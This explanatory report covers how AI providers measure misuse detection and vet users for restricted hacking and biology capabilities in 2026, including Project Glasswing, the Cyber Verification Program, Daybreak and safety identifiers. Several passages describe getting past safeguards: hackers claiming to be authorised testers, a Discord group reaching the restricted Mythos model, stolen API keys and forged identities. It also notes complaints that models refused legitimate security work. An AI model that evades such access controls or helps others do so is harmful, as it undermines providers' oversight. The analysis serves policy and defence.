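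Some operations are visible only to the provider, such as plans that nobody carried out. Suppose 20 of the provider's 40 cases left no public trace. Using the other 20, the 12 cases on the outsiders' list and the 6 that appear on both lists, the estimated number of publicly visible operations is 20 × 12 / 6 = 40. The outsiders' list provides no evidence of how many hidden operations there were. If the provider found all of them, the overall total is 60, but if it found only a fifth, the total is 140. The original estimate of 80 is right only if the provider finds hidden operations at the same rate as public ones.

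Providers could make such estimates much better by recording how they first learned of each case and publishing the totals. OpenAI's published influence cases often omit how it learned of them, so readers cannot tell which cases in the overlap came from tips and exclude them. OpenAI's public list of cases may also be much shorter than its internal one.

### Checks from outside

Testers can measure recall more directly by planting misuse. If they ran scripted fraud projects on 20 accounts and the provider banned 8 within a month, its recall for that kind of fraud would be about 40%. The provider would have to agree in advance, because the testers would otherwise be breaking its rules, but its investigators should not know which accounts were involved. The result would depend on how closely the scripts resembled real fraud.

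In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They then submitted the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's European reporting form. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, OpenAI had replied to one report after two weeks, without identifying which report it was answering.

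This is a poor response rate for a form that OpenAI offers for this purpose. But the test used only one account, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. CCDH tested whether OpenAI answers complaints about ChatGPT's output, not whether it detects users trying to cause harm.

An outside body could also review a sample of bans. In Europe, social media users can already take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. One of these bodies, the Appeals Centre, usually cannot judge account suspensions because platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content in the vast majority of these cases, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Reviewers of AI bans could easily run into the same problem, especially if the provider has deleted the conversations or never kept them.

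### What the law requires

At least one law in force in December 2026, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), requires the online services it covers to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including complaints and the use of automated tools. OpenAI and Anthropic published their European figures to comply with it. These figures count what providers did about the violations they found, and they have the same limits as other such counts. American law also requires child-safety reports, but those go to NCMEC rather than to the public.

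On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), after OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of its search function. The designation brings stricter duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

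Independent auditors could examine evidence that OpenAI does not publish, and researchers with access to data might be able to check its figures. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the audit and data-access duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function. Most of the misuse in OpenAI's threat reports involved writing, translating or planning, so an audit limited to search could miss it.

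## Vetting users for restricted capabilities in 2026

Audits and published figures cover misuse that has already happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone back to vetting users in advance for the abilities they consider most dangerous. OpenAI had mostly stopped advance vetting in 2022. Their trusted access programmes give approved users help with hacking and biology that other customers don't get.

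By April 2025, OpenAI had introduced identity checks for organisations using its API. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that the checks verified the organisation but not each of its users.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to members of a scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

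In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

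Anthropic now offers its most capable model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos 5.2 is only for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that they share the same underlying model, so approval mainly removes blocks.

### Access for security professionals

Security teams outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026, the program had one access tier and relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers and includes Mythos.

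OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security tools, and has two tiers. The table draws on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the provider checks | Work it is meant for |
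|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration; description of the work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations (up to 75 users) | Also proof of an established security team or testing firm | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations (up to 25 users) | Also authority to test critical systems; joint review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids |
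| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business; intended use | Much the same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate decision on eligibility | Advanced research on flaws, security tests |

Individuals who apply to OpenAI show a government ID through Persona, an identity-checking company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Individuals need a physical security key to log in, which makes a verified account harder to steal. Persona also checks businesses, and OpenAI then does its own review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

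Of the two Daybreak tiers, Red allows far more than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue also leaves the normal safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model.

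Anthropic requires data retention for members of its programme so that it can look for misuse. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, but Anthropic now admits them for internal work if it has already exempted them from retention on Fable or Mythos. These customers face unusually few blocks and have no stored conversations, so a mistake in vetting them would be especially hard to detect.

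OpenAI handles zero retention separately from Daybreak approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model, needs its own approval, and customers who want zero retention with it generally also have to use Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated checks.

### Access for biologists

Most routes to access for biologists go through an institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted service. It also offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model, to approved organisations. The model has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). University laboratories in the United States have a separate academic plan.

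Anthropic wrote in an announcement for scientists that it at first limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on access to Mythos. Biologists and chemists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies by default, and its interim exception for customers with zero retention covers only the cyber programme. Limiting the exception in this way is sensible, because the covert platform for biologists had relied on a zero-retention service.

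### Blocking one end user

Vetting a customer does not identify that customer's end users. To tell end users apart, OpenAI recommends safety identifiers, which resemble the end-user IDs it briefly required in 2022. The customer makes each identifier by scrambling a username or email address, so OpenAI can recognise a repeat user without learning who they are.

Suppose a tutoring application has 50,000 students and one keeps asking how to make a nerve agent. If OpenAI has an identifier for each student, it can block that student alone. Otherwise, it can act only against the whole application. It may send a warning and, if the requests continue for about a week, cut off the application's access to GPT-5. OpenAI also describes a milder step, delaying a suspicious user's answer until it has run more checks. So far, it may restrict identifiers linked to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

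Safety identifiers work well when the customer is honest, but they are optional, so a reseller can leave them out or invent a new one for every request. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a wrongly blocked user would need a new one from the customer. A careless customer could also give a new one to someone OpenAI had rightly blocked.

### From the application to the person

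Reviewers in 2026 ask who a person or institution is and which capability they need, whereas OpenAI's reviewers in 2020 mainly asked what an application did and how people might misuse it. A bank can now have Defense Access for most of its security staff and Red Team Access for a dozen testers, while the biology safeguards stay on for all of them.

Applicants now also have to provide better evidence. OpenAI's old form asked for a LinkedIn profile and a video the developer had made. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough and prefers sources it can check itself, such as public registries. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work. This is much harder to fake than typing a claim to be an authorised tester into Claude, as several hackers did. But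 Anthropic still has to rely largely on the firm's word that it has permission for each test.

Application review continues where a customer wants to offer a restricted capability to others. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service or product, and does not yet accept products that let outsiders prompt the model. OpenAI's reviewers had the same worry about open-ended applications in 2020.

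Restricting a capability also works for longer than restricting a model, because ordinary models soon catch up. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, so only its safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic restricts on Mythos.

### What the first months show

Anthropic's September report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of distillation, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills.

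Effective safeguards may be part of the reason, since Zhipu and the bird flu researcher both turned to less protected models. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and none found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that someone will probably find one.

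Mythos was also available to only about 200 selected organisations, and misuse might be rare in such a group even without safeguards. This can't explain Fable's record, because Anthropic said in June that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But Fable had been on sale only since June, and customers lost access for part of that time. The hacker who attacked Mexican government agencies used Claude for about seven weeks, so a similar campaign that began on Fable in July could easily have escaped notice until September.

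A group that talked on a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

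About two weeks later, the group reportedly still had access. The group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, which may be why the September report doesn't count the incident as misuse. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The incident still reflects poorly on monitoring, since only about 50 organisations were supposed to have the model. A spy with the same contractor's access could have used it for a cyberattack.

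### Small defenders and independent scientists

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. Security professionals also complained that models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

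The newer programmes reach many more people, and approval can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described Claude blocking their work in the morning and Anthropic approving their application that afternoon. But individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone who looks for security flaws independently may need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real, and OpenAI's August test suggests that Blue access adds little for the most advanced work of this kind. Scientists without an institution have even fewer options.

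Anthropic's main answer is to put Mythos inside security products. A hospital using one might receive suggested patches without being able to ask Mythos for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, and announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI also works with security companies, including CrowdStrike and Cisco, and subsidises access for some non-profits and open-source maintainers.

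These products should help a hospital that needs a patch, but they are less useful to a researcher whose question the designer didn't foresee. They also favour companies that already have access. Futurum Group's *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, an analyst's commentary, describes approval as a competitive advantage that most security vendors can't obtain.

### False identities and weak vendors

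Identity checks can fail because of forged documents, borrowed accounts belonging to real people, or faults in the checking system. GTG-50020 got past such checks at other companies. OpenAI has admitted to a technical fault in its own process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again, but does not say how many accounts there were or whether anyone had misused them.

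Both companies add protections that apply after approval. OpenAI's physical keys make it harder to take over an account. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys every seven days and will stop accepting API keys from them on December 15, 2026. Replacing keys weekly would have hindered the ShinyHunters affiliates who used one stolen key for about three weeks. It would not stop an insider like the contractor in the Mythos case, whose identity was presumably genuine. Background checks, which Anthropic expects for its two higher tiers, might help with insiders, but customers only have to attest that they do them.

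### Who decides, and for how long it matters

Providers decide who can do certain kinds of research with the best models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, gives general reasons for refusing an organisation, including doubts about its identity, its legal environment and its customers. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but neither company's help pages offer an appeal to an independent body.

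Governments can also overrule providers. On June 12, 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everybody. It objected that the government had given no specific details of its concern, and argued that decisions to block a model should follow a transparent and fair process set out in law. This argument is reasonable, and a researcher whom Anthropic denies access could make a similar one.

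Vetting, like a refusal, also becomes much less useful once an equally capable model is available elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Both providers reply that restricted access gives defenders a head start. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged that the slow part was now the human work of confirming each flaw, reporting it and getting it fixed.
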